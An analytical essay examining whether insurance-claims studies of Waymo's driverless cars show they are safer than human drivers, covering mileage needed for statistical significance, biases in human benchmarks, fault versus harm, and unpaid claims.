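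A total of 3.9 million driverless miles was enough to show a difference in property-damage claims. When Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles, Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That remains true of deaths, but not of common events such as property damage. The size of the improvement matters as much as the mileage. A reduction of around 90% in injury claims was easy to detect over 25.3 million miles, but a reduction of 20% would have been very hard.

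In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo described 6.1 million miles of driving and acknowledged that this was too little to draw conclusions about the most severe collisions.

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which comes to about 22 million miles a year. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it drives 22 million miles in about six weeks. The chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put Waymo's total above 300 million miles in October 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

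Waymo has therefore driven more than 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. It also changes with the human death rate. At the 2023 rate, which was higher than the one Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet without deaths would need only 238 million miles.

How many miles Waymo needs to prove its cars are safer depends on how much safer they are. If they cut deaths by only 20%, it would need 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at its present pace. If they halve deaths, an exact Poisson calculation with the 2013 rate gives about 1.8 billion miles, or seven to eight more years. If they cut deaths by 80%, 578 million miles would probably be enough, which Waymo would reach in the first half of 2028. These figures all use a national death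 rate, which includes rural highways where Waymo does not operate.

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It combines deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer such crashes than the human benchmark through June 2026. The published figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but it does not settle whether Waymo's death rate is lower. Human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the same distance, so if all three Waymo crashes had been fatal, its death rate would not be much lower than theirs.

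Simulation can provide some evidence before more claims accumulate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulation represents the cars and the people around them.

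Claims are most useful for smaller fleets. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, although Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. Human drivers would average about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths would be uninformative. At the human rates in the Waymo study, they would have about 31 property-damage claims and ten injury claims. Four or fewer injury claims would be significantly below that benchmark, but Tesla would have to publish its claims and say which miles were driverless for anyone else to make the comparison.

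Regulators don't have to wait for a statistically significant claim rate either, because a handful of incidents can make a specific fault obvious even when the fleet's overall claim frequency is very low. In November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and ordered them off freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

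### A few very large claims

Most of the uncertainty about cost comes from rare claims that cost millions of dollars. Suppose that one in 500 injury claims against human drivers costs $5 million, perhaps for a lifetime of care, and the rest cost $20,000 each. The average is about $30,000, and the large claims make up a third of the total cost. At 1.04 claims per million miles, injury claims against human drivers cost about $31,000 per million miles.

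A fleet could have 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers and still have slightly higher claim costs. For example, it might have 0.08 ordinary injury claims per million miles but very large claims three times as often as human drivers. The ordinary claims would cost $1,600 per million miles and the very large ones about $31,000, for a total of about $33,000. Over 25.3 million miles, this fleet would have an 85% chance of no very large claims, in which case its record would look as good as Waymo's.

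Nothing in Waymo's record suggests that its cars are like this, and its low rate of serious-injury crashes is evidence against it. But two injury claims are too few to estimate how often a $5 million claim occurs. One way insurers handle this is to give a fleet's own record only partial weight, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes.

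Robotaxi companies may also face more large claims for reasons unrelated to how their cars drive. Marchant (2020) argues that a lawyer could almost always say that an automated car should have detected and avoided a crash, and that juries may be especially harsh on unfamiliar AI. On this view, manufacturers' total liability could rise even as crashes become rarer. Legal commentary on Mondaq likewise warns companies about high-value suits by single plaintiffs.

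Policy limits widen the gap. An insurer generally pays an injured person no more than the limit of the driver's policy, and in the years used for the human benchmark, California required only $15,000 of cover per person. A spinal injury might therefore appear in the human records as a $15,000 claim, while the same injury caused by a robotaxi could cost its company millions.

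## Did the human drivers face the same roads and risks?

Waymo's cars drove their 25.3 million miles as taxis, mostly on city streets and often at night. The human drivers in Swiss Re's records used every kind of road, and nobody measured how far they drove. Some of the gap in claims per mile could therefore come from driving conditions rather than the driver. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing by miles does not make two groups comparable unless geography, road type and operating conditions also match. These requirements come from the RAVE checklist, which academics, developers and insurers drew up for studies of automated vehicles' safety records.

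Such corrections can be large. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* re-examines one manufacturer's claim that its more automated vehicles crashed 43% less often than its less automated ones. Correcting for differences in exposure reduced the gap to 10%.

The published reduction in claims is too small if the human benchmark claim rate is too low for the roads Waymo used, and too large if that rate is too high.

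### Human mileage

Waymo measures how far its cars drive by tracking their positions and calibrating the distance against wheel readings. The researchers had to estimate human mileage from the number of insured cars and, in the 2023 study, a statewide average distance per car.

If people in San Francisco drive 25% less than the state average, using that average to estimate their mileage makes their claim rate look 25% lower than it is. The traffic counts behind the estimate also include delivery vans, taxis and visitors' cars, which can make local private cars seem to travel further than they do. Both errors would make human drivers look safer than they are, and Waymo look worse by comparison.

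Berkeley researchers Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, still object that the estimate may be inaccurate. They also criticize the 2023 study for pooling data from San Francisco and Phoenix, since a good record in one city could hide a poor one in the other.

Di Lillo and colleagues argued that human mileage would have to be underestimated by 49% to create a false result. The published intervals in the 2023 study imply smaller margins. The property-damage difference would fail the no-overlap test if people had driven about 43% further than estimated, and the injury difference would fail if they had driven only 17% further.

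The 2024 results would hold up under a much larger error in the estimate of how far people drove. The true distance would have to be 3.6 times the estimate before Waymo's injury interval reached the benchmark for all drivers, or 2.9 times for drivers of recent models. For property damage, the multiples are 4.6 and 3.7. If the estimate were 12,000 miles a year for the average car, the true figure would have to be about 35,000 to overturn even the weakest of these results, and an error that large is not believable.

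A smaller error could still affect the benchmark for recent models. New cars usually cover more miles a year than old ones, so a single average for all cars would overstate the newer cars' claim rate. If the newer cars drove 20% further than the researchers assumed, the expected claims would fall from 63 to about 53 for property damage and from 21 to about 18 for injury. Waymo's reductions would then be 83% and 89%, instead of 86% and 90%.

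Some researchers use a method called induced exposure, which doesn't require mileage. They count a type of crash that the technology should not affect, such as being hit from behind, and use it to estimate how much a vehicle was on the road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, consider this method poorly suited to driverless cars because software that does all the driving can influence every type of crash, including how often other cars hit the vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* applies a version of the method to rear-end crashes and otherwise compares the mix of crash types. This approach can include companies that publish no mileage, but it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

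### Freeways and slow streets

The human claims include crashes on freeways, where Waymo did almost none of its driverless driving during the claims studies. Freeways carry fast traffic, but they have no intersections, few pedestrians and usually a barrier between the two directions. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the national death rate per mile in 2023 was 2.7 times higher on surface streets (all roads other than freeways) than on freeways. It also cites a study of cars fitted with recording equipment that found the crash rate on interstates was 20% of the rate in urban driving.

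Suppose that human drivers do 40% of their miles on freeways, with 1 claim per million miles, and 60% on surface streets, with 4. These are hypothetical figures, but the ratio of four to one lies between the two published ones. The benchmark for all roads is:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 claims per million miles

The right benchmark for a fleet that never uses freeways is 4 claims per million miles. The published kind of benchmark would be 2.8, which is 30% too low. A robotaxi fleet with 2.8 claims per million miles would therefore look no better than human drivers, even though its claim rate was 30% lower than theirs on the same type of road.

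*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 claims benchmark as a "conservatively high" estimate for surface streets. The benchmark is actually too low for surface streets because it includes freeways. The error understates the case for Waymo, which employs all five authors.

This advantage would shrink in any later claims study that included Waymo's freeway trips. Such a study would also need local freeway figures, since Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found 2.4 vehicles in injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta but 0.7 in Phoenix.

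Waymo may have an advantage in injury claims if its cars drive more on slow surface streets than human drivers do. TechSpot reports that, in the 2026 IIHS study, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower impacts injure fewer people, so a fleet on slow streets should have fewer injury claims however well it drives. But these figures are shares of crashes rather than miles, and Waymo would also have a high share on slow streets if its software prevented most of the crashes that people have on faster ones. We would need both groups' mileage by speed limit to separate the two explanations.

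### Where the cars drove

The claims studies group human drivers by where they keep their cars, so a suburban commuter's crash in the city centre counts towards the suburb. This makes safe and dangerous areas look more alike than they are, and would make the benchmark too low for a taxi fleet that spends much of its time in the centre. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2023 claims study weighted its benchmark by Waymo's miles in each ZIP code, which is finer than weighting by city. That would correct some of the mismatch, but the benchmark would still use the claims of people who live in each ZIP code to estimate the risk on its streets.

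Chen and colleagues addressed the problem by using police reports, which record where a crash happened. They split the counties around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco into cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell, they divided the number of human-driven cars in crashes during 2022 by an estimate of the miles people drove there. They then weighted these rates by Waymo's driverless miles in each cell, much as the claims studies weighted their human benchmarks. The Waymo data covered 21.9 million miles up to the end of June 2024.

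For example, a county might have a quiet area, where people have 2 crashes per million miles, and a busy one, where they have 6. If people do three-quarters of their driving in the quiet area, the county average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that splits its miles evenly between the two areas should be compared with a benchmark of 4, a third higher than the county average.

Reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 14% in Phoenix, 21% in Los Angeles and 38% in San Francisco. The San Francisco rate went from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's trips were concentrated in commercial areas and on the routes between them, while people did a larger share of their driving in residential areas.

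| Outcome of crash | Phoenix | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | +14% | +21% | +38% |
| Any injury | +19% | +34% | +38% |
| Airbag deployment | +12% | +24% | +32% |
| Serious injury or death | +20% | −1% | +47% |
| Death | +16% | −7% | +10% |

The changes for deaths are all uncertain because there were few fatal crashes, and the change for serious injuries in Los Angeles is indistinguishable from zero.

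If the increases for injury crashes also applied to injury claims, the 26 claims expected from human drivers in the 2024 study would become about 31 to 36. That correction is probably too large, because the claims benchmark may already include some adjustment by ZIP code.

The 2023 claims study had less of this bias. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mainly in the Sunset, a district with a lower crash rate than the rest of the city. Its early fleet of Chrysler Pacificas drove 909,000 miles in Chandler, near Phoenix, almost a quarter of the study's driverless miles. Reweighting changed the Chandler benchmark by only 1%. Waymo's cars faced clearly higher risks than the county averages only as the service spread into north-eastern San Francisco and central Phoenix.

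Chen and colleagues also date Waymo's millionth driverless mile in San Francisco to July 2023, which implies that about a quarter of the earlier study's 3.9 million miles were driven there, not three-quarters. This supports the suspicion that the 2024 claims paper swapped the two cities' shares of those miles.

The reweighting relies on public data, so outsiders can check it, but many Californian police forces report few or no damage-only crashes. Traffic data are also sparse for local roads, and a cell can contain both a dangerous avenue and a quiet side street. Chen and colleagues think such coarse cells tend to make the correction too small.

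A cell full of bars may have a high crash rate because its streets are difficult or because some of its drivers are drunk. A sober driver there would face the risk from the streets and some of the risk from drunk driving, since drunk drivers hit other people too. Reweighting counts the whole of the higher rate in the human benchmark. This is correct when comparing Waymo with the people who drive there now, but too generous to Waymo when comparing it with a careful driver on the same streets.

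### Hours, weather and the pandemic

Neither claims study adjusted for the time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove 40.5% of their driverless miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., while human drivers drove 24.1% of theirs. The human rate of police-reported crashes in those hours was 25% above the daily average. During the morning commute, when that rate was 34% below average, Waymo's cars drove 9% of their miles and human drivers drove 14.9%.

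Reweighting by hour of day raised the human benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes, 5% for injury crashes and 12% for serious injuries or deaths. Human drivers in the claims studies therefore probably drove at safer times than Waymo, as well as on safer roads. But Chen and colleagues had hourly figures only for San Francisco in 2016. They also could not adjust for time and place together, and multiplying the two corrections would give the wrong answer if nightlife districts are dangerous mainly at night.

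Weather, by contrast, favors Waymo in the comparison. Waymo suspends service when rain, fog or blowing sand passes set thresholds, but some people keep driving, and their claims stay in the benchmark. The effect is probably small because severe weather is uncommon in these cities, and earlier studies differ on how much bad weather changes crash rates. Nobody has measured how many miles people drive in such conditions, so Chen and colleagues made no correction. Waymo adds that none of its cities at the time had appreciable snow, so neither record is much evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

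The human claims in the 2024 study came from 2017 to 2022, but Waymo did most of its driving later. American death rates per mile rose sharply in 2020 and had begun to fall by 2024, according to Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues. If claim rates followed the same pattern, the human benchmark would be slightly too high for 2023 and 2024, which would make Waymo look better by comparison than it should.

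Claims may not have followed the same trend as deaths, though. Emptier roads let people drive faster, which makes crashes deadlier, but drivers are also less likely to bump another car in a queue. If people cut their driving in 2020 by more than the researchers allowed for, the mileage estimate would be too high and the benchmark for that year too low. Separate human claim rates for each year would show which effect was larger.

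### Ride-hail drivers

A taxi goes where customers want to go and stops at the kerb far more often than a private car, frequently at an address it has never served before. Human ride-hail drivers face the same demands, so they might be a better benchmark than private motorists. But Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across the range of outcomes it studies.

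*Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), explains that national data show where crashes happen but do not break down mileage in the same way. UMTRI therefore worked with General Motors and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study ride-hail drivers in San Francisco whose cars carried recording equipment. The project had support from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, which wanted a benchmark for its driverless fleet.

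Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covers 5.6 million miles driven by human ridehail drivers between 2016 and 2018, excluding some roads with speed limits above 35 miles per hour. It combines data from two overlapping fleets in a statistical model and estimates 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,414 miles. Cruise judged that 66 crashes carried a meaningful risk of injury, a rate of 11.76 per million miles.

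The full rate of 64.9 is about 20 times the rate of property-damage claims in the 2024 study, mainly because recording equipment picks up knocks that never lead to a claim. A claims study that used it as the human benchmark would make almost any robotaxi fleet look very safe. Even 11.76 would be far too high, because it includes crashes that risked injury but hurt no one, and crashes for which the ride-hail driver was not to blame. Cruise halved the full rate to 32.45 by assuming that its human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, but it did not determine who was responsible for each one.

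Chen and Shladover suspect that the Michigan figure is too high even as a count of crashes. Some crashes may appear twice because the two fleets' records did not match exactly. The Michigan researchers also had a high-confidence rate for a small part of the city, but used a different, higher rate for the whole city.

For their own comparison, Chen and Shladover used Uber drivers' crashes and trips in San Francisco in 2020, as reported to California's public utilities regulator. Driverless Waymo cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, and driverless Cruise cars crashed more often, but they judged the samples too small to settle which was safer.

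They counted Uber crashes by where they happened, but counted miles only from trips that both started and ended in the city. A crash on the way in from the airport could add to the crashes without adding to the miles, which would make Uber drivers look worse. But Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues note that ride-hail companies in California have no common reporting standard and probably leave out some minor crashes, which would make the drivers look better.

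The claims studies include one group of professional drivers, Waymo employees driving with the automation switched off. Over the 25.3 million miles of the 2024 study, the driverless cars had 84% fewer property-damage claims per mile than these employees and 86% fewer injury claims. The employees were not carrying paying passengers, but they are closer to a professional benchmark than private motorists are. The gap between them and the driverless cars is almost as wide as the gap for private motorists.

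### Empty cars

A private car always has at least one person in it, but a robotaxi is empty between rides, so a crash during that time can injure fewer people.

Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, but this matters less for liability claims than for a count of everyone hurt. A driver who causes a crash cannot claim for their own injuries under their own liability cover, so the human benchmark already leaves those injuries out. Passengers can claim against the driver, however, and an empty robotaxi has no passengers. The size of this effect depends on how many people ride in each kind of car, and the claims studies did not adjust for that.

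Waymo points out that an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and that its crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as its crashes with injuries. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, so the similar fall is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the difference.

Empty trips also add miles without transporting anyone. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, its nine property-damage claims would come to about 0.59 per million miles with a passenger, instead of 0.36 per million miles overall. That would still be 81% below the benchmark for all drivers, most of whose miles took at least the driver somewhere.

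If robotaxis have a fifth as many crashes per mile as human drivers, they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced, an increase of over 400%, before they caused a net rise in crashes. Waymo's safety page wrongly gives the threshold as an 80% increase in total driving. The 400% figure applies only to rides that replace human driving, because a ride that replaces a walk or a train journey adds some risk from the first mile.

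### Average, sober or professional drivers

None of these corrections settles which drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. TechSpot objects that a comparison with that average may show little about how the software compares with an attentive, unimpaired driver.

Waymo defends the average as the right choice for measuring its effect on current road safety. Researchers have judged airbags and automatic braking the same way, by asking how crashes changed across the people who actually drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues accept that the public may also expect more of a machine. They argue that since society already asks people not to drive drunk, an automated system should do at least as well as an unimpaired driver.

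That standard is difficult to turn into a claim rate. Police and insurers may learn that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive without crashing. Some of Waymo's simulations use an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard, but that driver has no annual mileage from which to calculate a rate. The researcher Noah Goodall used studies that had recorded people's everyday driving to compare how risk varied with the driver's condition. Goodall estimated that a "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" driver would crash at two-thirds of the average rate.

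Applying Goodall's ratio to the 2024 claims study would reduce the claims expected from all drivers from 78 to 52 for property damage and from 26 to about 17 for injury. Waymo's nine and two claims would still be 83% and 88% lower. But the ratio covers all crashes, including those caused by others. Impaired drivers probably cause a larger share of their crashes, so sober drivers might have over a third fewer liability claims than average. Even if they had half as many, 39 for property damage and 13 for injury, the upper ends of Waymo's intervals would still be lower, at about 17 and 7.

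For someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis, the most relevant comparison is with whoever would have driven instead. At one in the morning, that might be a customer who has been drinking, a sober friend or an Uber driver at the end of a long shift. A single benchmark cannot represent all three, and the claims studies do not show how often each would have driven.

### How far the biases could change the result

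The known differences in roads, places and hours mostly make Waymo look worse in the comparison, as does the choice of statewide mileage. Differences in exposure to bad weather, empty seats and any use of a single mileage figure for both old and new cars probably make it look better. The average driver is also an easier standard to beat than a sober driver.

A deliberately harsh calculation applies only the adjustments that make Waymo look worse. Drivers of recent models would be expected to have 63 property-damage claims and 21 injury claims. Suppose those cars drove 20% further than the researchers assumed, sober drivers have half as many claims as average ones, and weather and changes since the pandemic take off another 10%. The expected claims then fall to about 24 and 8. The upper ends of Waymo's intervals are still lower, at 17.1 and 7.2, but the injury margin is so small that a few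 late claims would remove it. Adding just the freeway correction, with the hypothetical rates used earlier, would raise the expected injury claims to about 11.

Differences in exposure therefore do not easily explain the property-damage result. The injury result probably holds too, but it depends more on factors nobody has measured, especially street speeds and the number of passengers. Swiss Re's files cannot supply this information, because they record where an owner keeps a car but not when, how fast or with whom the owner drives it.

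## Does a liability claim measure safety or blame?

If another driver runs a red light and hits a Waymo car, any injury claim counts against that driver, not Waymo, however serious the injury. The claims studies therefore measure only the harm that each group of drivers has to pay for, rather than all the harm in their crashes.

### How adjusters assign responsibility

American motor liability mostly rests on negligence. An injured person has to show that the driver took less care than a reasonable driver would have, and that this caused the loss. Few claims reach a judge, so adjusters usually apply this test themselves, taking into account what a court would do. Di Lillo and colleagues distinguish legal fault from the percentage of responsibility that an adjuster gives each party. They count each paid claim once, whether the driver was 10% responsible or wholly responsible.

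State law affects which claims end in payment. Suppose a cyclist has $20,000 of injuries and was 60% to blame for the collision. In California or Arizona, the driver's insurer still owes 40%, or $8,000, so the claim counts. In Texas, a claimant who was more than half to blame gets nothing, and the claim closes without payment. In Virginia and Maryland, even slight blame usually defeats the claim. These rules don't favour either side in the Waymo studies, because the researchers compared drivers within the same cities. But the same driving would produce different claim rates in different states. In February 2026, two insurers' associations urged Congress to leave liability rules to the states (Insurance Journal, *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades*, 2026), so the differences may well last.

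Legal negligence has also moved some way from everyday blame. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a chapter on the law of driverless cars, quotes a 1984 report in which the New South Wales Law Reform Commission observed that courts had stretched the idea of fault in road accidents to compensate more victims. The commission added that relatively few drivers would be liable if courts applied the ordinary standard strictly. Some paid claims against human drivers therefore reflect small lapses that few people would call careless.

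When a car has no human driver, lawyers may turn from ordinary negligence to product liability, as Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms* predicts. One form of product liability depends on whether the manufacturer took reasonable care in designing the product, rather than whether a driver took care at a particular junction. Waymo designs the software and owns the cars, so it could face either kind of claim. If a product-liability policy pays for an injury, a count of motor claims could miss it.

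### Why count only the crashes a driver is responsible for?

A count of all crashes reflects the driving of people who hit the car as well as the software's own driving. The first eight crashes listed in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of early test cars in California, happened between October 2014 and July 2015. The test car was at fault in none of them and standing still in six, and five were rear-end collisions. A liability count would attribute none of these crashes to the software, which seems right for a car that was waiting at a junction.

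Counting all crashes and counting only at-fault crashes can lead to opposite conclusions about the same cars. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* counts 14 crashes over 2.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2010 and 2016, and attributes all 14 to the other driver. Yet the cars' rate of reported minor crashes was 1.30 times the human rate, partly because many human drivers don't report theirs.

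Waymo's software made mistakes, and employees behind the wheel caught some of them. Waymo's simulations suggested that without those employees there would have been seven more crashes, all caused by the Waymo car.

Waymo (2024) presents the second Swiss Re study as robust evidence that the company bore no responsibility for the vast majority of its collisions. The study doesn't show that. It is much better evidence that Waymo rarely has to pay for a crash than that it rarely causes one, because a claim can be missing for reasons other than lack of fault. In many of Waymo's reported collisions, the cars barely touched, so there was nothing worth claiming for, whoever was to blame.

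### Blameless crashes that a careful driver would avoid

A robotaxi might brake hard whenever a plastic bag blows across the road, when a careful human would recognize the bag and drive on. If drivers behind keep hitting it, adjusters will usually hold them responsible for following too closely. A fleet of such cars could therefore have very few liability claims while injuring people every week.

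Paid claims can also miss pedestrian injuries that a more cautious driver might have prevented. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school on January 23, 2026. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, an adjuster may find no negligence because no reasonable driver could have stopped in time. The injury then never enters the count of paid claims. An investigator may instead ask whether a cautious driver would have slowed down well before, on seeing a school and parked cars that could hide a child.

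Liability claims barely measure how well a car avoids collisions that other drivers' mistakes would otherwise cause, which is a large part of driving skill. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* says that an automated car cannot avoid many of these collisions, and some surely are unavoidable. But in Waymo's own simulations of fatal crashes, the software avoided most of those that another driver had started.

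### Splitting the injury result

The figures in the 2024 study make it possible to estimate how much of the 92% reduction in injury claims comes from fewer injury crashes. Over the 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 28 crashes with a reported injury, compared with 97 expected for human drivers. Both counts include crashes that someone else caused.

| | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Waymo as a fraction of human |
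|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 97 | 28 | 0.29 |
| Injury claims | 26 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Claims per 100 injury crashes | 27 | 7 | 0.27 |

Waymo had 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the share of those crashes that became claims was 73% smaller. Its claims were therefore 0.29 × 0.27 = 0.08 of the human level, a reduction of about 92%. The two differences contribute about equally to that reduction. If Waymo's injury crashes had led to claims as often as human drivers' did, it would have had between seven and eight claims instead of two, and the reduction would have been 71%.

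Chance alone probably doesn't explain the smaller share. If each of Waymo's 28 crashes had a 27% chance of leading to a claim, there would be two or fewer claims only about 1% of the time. But the size of the difference is very uncertain. The 95% interval for Waymo's share runs from about 1% to 23%, and two late claims would double the best estimate.

The simplest explanation is that Waymo was responsible for a smaller share of its crashes. Suppose that human drivers were at least partly responsible for half of their 97 injury crashes, or about 48. Their 26 paid claims would then come from a little over half of those crashes. At the same rate, Waymo's two claims would correspond to about four crashes for which it was responsible, and others would have caused the remaining 24. On these assumptions, Waymo's cars caused 92% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but were in only 50% fewer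 injury crashes caused by others. The 92% would then be a fair measure of the software's mistakes, but would overstate how much less often people get hurt around its cars.

Other explanations are possible. Waymo has to report even slight injuries, and a passenger with a sore wrist may never file a claim. If Waymo's 28 injuries were milder on average than those in human crashes, fewer would become claims regardless of who was to blame. People may also behave differently when the other party is a company with cameras on its cars.

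The calculation also combines records that don't match. Waymo's injury crashes come from its reports to the federal government, while estimates of human injury crashes rely on police reports and usually add an allowance for unreported crashes. If the 97 includes the standard allowance of 32%, about 31 of those crashes come from the allowance. Without them, the human share would be 39% instead of 27%, and the gap with Waymo would be wider. Such benchmarks also tend to count every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, even if only one driver is liable. The claims come from insurers' files, and nobody has linked the 28 crashes to the two claims. The split is therefore a rough estimate, and the "almost four times" could easily be two or six.

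### Who files a claim, and who gets paid

Adjusters sometimes split the blame when there is no witness, so some human drivers' insurers pay for crashes those drivers didn't cause. Waymo's cars record the scene from every side, so the company can defeat a false or exaggerated claim that might have succeeded against a person. If good video would have defeated a fifth of the paid injury claims against human drivers, expected claims would fall from 26 to about 21, and Waymo's reduction would be 90%. The recordings can also prove Waymo wrong, but Waymo holds them, and an injured person may need a lawyer to get them. Insurance Journal reports that the American Property Casualty Association, one of the two insurers' groups that wrote to Congress, wants crash data to be available to establish what happened.

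Private settlements could lower the claim count for either human drivers or Waymo. A human driver may pay $400 for a scratched door to keep the insurer from finding out. Waymo could pay a repair bill directly, and whether that counts as a claim depends on how the company keeps its records. Di Lillo and colleagues don't mention such payments. Private settlements are more likely to affect the property-damage count than the injury count, since few people with a serious injury would settle without an insurer or a lawyer.

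Several other factors should raise Waymo's count. Alphabet, its parent company, can pay any judgment, so a lawyer has more reason to take a case against Waymo than against a driver with minimal insurance. Passengers in private cars are often the driver's relatives or friends and may not want to claim against them, whereas a robotaxi passenger has no such loyalty. If a human driver flees or has no insurance, the victim is left to claim on their own policy. The human benchmark covers only insured drivers, and hit-and-run victims usually can't find out whose insurer to claim from, but Waymo's cars have the company's name on them.

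People may also hold a driverless car responsible for crashes that it didn't cause. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports how participants judged such crashes. They noticed that the person in the automated car had no control, imagined that person driving, and concluded that a human would have avoided the crash. They then judged the car's maker more liable than either a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. The effect was stronger among people who distrusted automated vehicles. These are opinions about hypothetical crashes, so they suggest that people might be more willing to claim against Waymo but don't show that they are.

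Judges seem to have a similar bias. The legal scholar Rachlinski reports experiments in which 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one that caused an accident in identical circumstances. They also treated identical injuries as more serious when the self-driving vehicle had caused them. According to a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the test case involved a taxi from a company's fleet, which is unusually close to Waymo's situation. An adjuster who expects judges to treat self-driving vehicles this way has a reason to settle.

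The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes an experiment with the opposite result. When a human and a machine shared control of a car, people blamed the human more, whichever was the main driver. The results may differ because a driverless taxi has no human at the controls to blame.

Waymo's approach to liability could also raise its claim count. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* credits the company with accepting in advance that it is liable for how its system drives. A company that accepts liability should contest fewer valid claims, and every payment adds to the count.

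Attitudes to machines, Waymo's wealth and its willingness to pay would all make its crashes more likely to lead to paid claims, so they can't explain why so few did. Video, milder injuries, late claims and a lower share of responsibility could explain it. The last is probably the largest factor, since it would only require the software to make few mistakes while other people kept making theirs. Waymo could test this by publishing the adjuster's finding on responsibility, or an independent one, for each of the 28 injury crashes.

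### Were unpaid human claims left out?

Claims that close without payment could distort the comparison if the researchers removed them from Waymo's record but not from the human one. The wording of the 2024 paper raises this possibility because it describes the human benchmark as including all third-party liability claims, but Waymo's count as claims that were paid or likely to be paid.

In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Di Lillo and colleagues write that "for the purposes of this study" they use paid and likely-to-be-paid claims as a sign of responsibility. They probably applied this filter to both robotaxi and human claims, since that is the most natural reading of the footnote and they later called their benchmark "responsibility-calibrated". But they don't state this outright in either paper, and their description of Swiss Re's 600,000 claims doesn't mention removing the unpaid ones.

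If the human data still include unpaid claims, the expected counts are too high by the share of claims that insurers closed without payment. Neither paper gives that share, so this table shows results for three assumed values, using the benchmark for all drivers.

| Share of human claims unpaid | Expected property-damage claims | Waymo's reduction | Expected injury claims | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
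| None | 78 | 88% | 26 | 92% |
| 10% | 70 | 87% | 23 | 91% |
| 25% | 59 | 85% | 20 | 90% |
| 40% | 47 | 81% | 16 | 87% |

Waymo's reductions would remain even at the highest of these. The benchmark for all drivers would fall to the upper end of Waymo's interval only if about 72% of the human injury claims were unpaid. For the benchmark based on recent models, the share is about 66%. For property damage, the shares are 78% and 73%, respectively.

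The finding that a smaller share of Waymo's injury crashes become claims depends much more on whether the human data excludes unpaid claims than the overall reduction does. If a quarter of the human injury claims were unpaid, human drivers would have about 20 paid claims per 100 injury crashes instead of 27. Waymo's share would then be more than a third of the human share, and even if its true rate matched the human rate, it would have two or fewer claims about 6% of the time by chance. Swiss Re could settle the question by stating how it selected the human claims.

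### Safety failures that leave no claim

Dangerous driving doesn't always injure someone, and it can injure people without a collision. The best-documented recent example involves school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after stopping for them, while the arm was still out.

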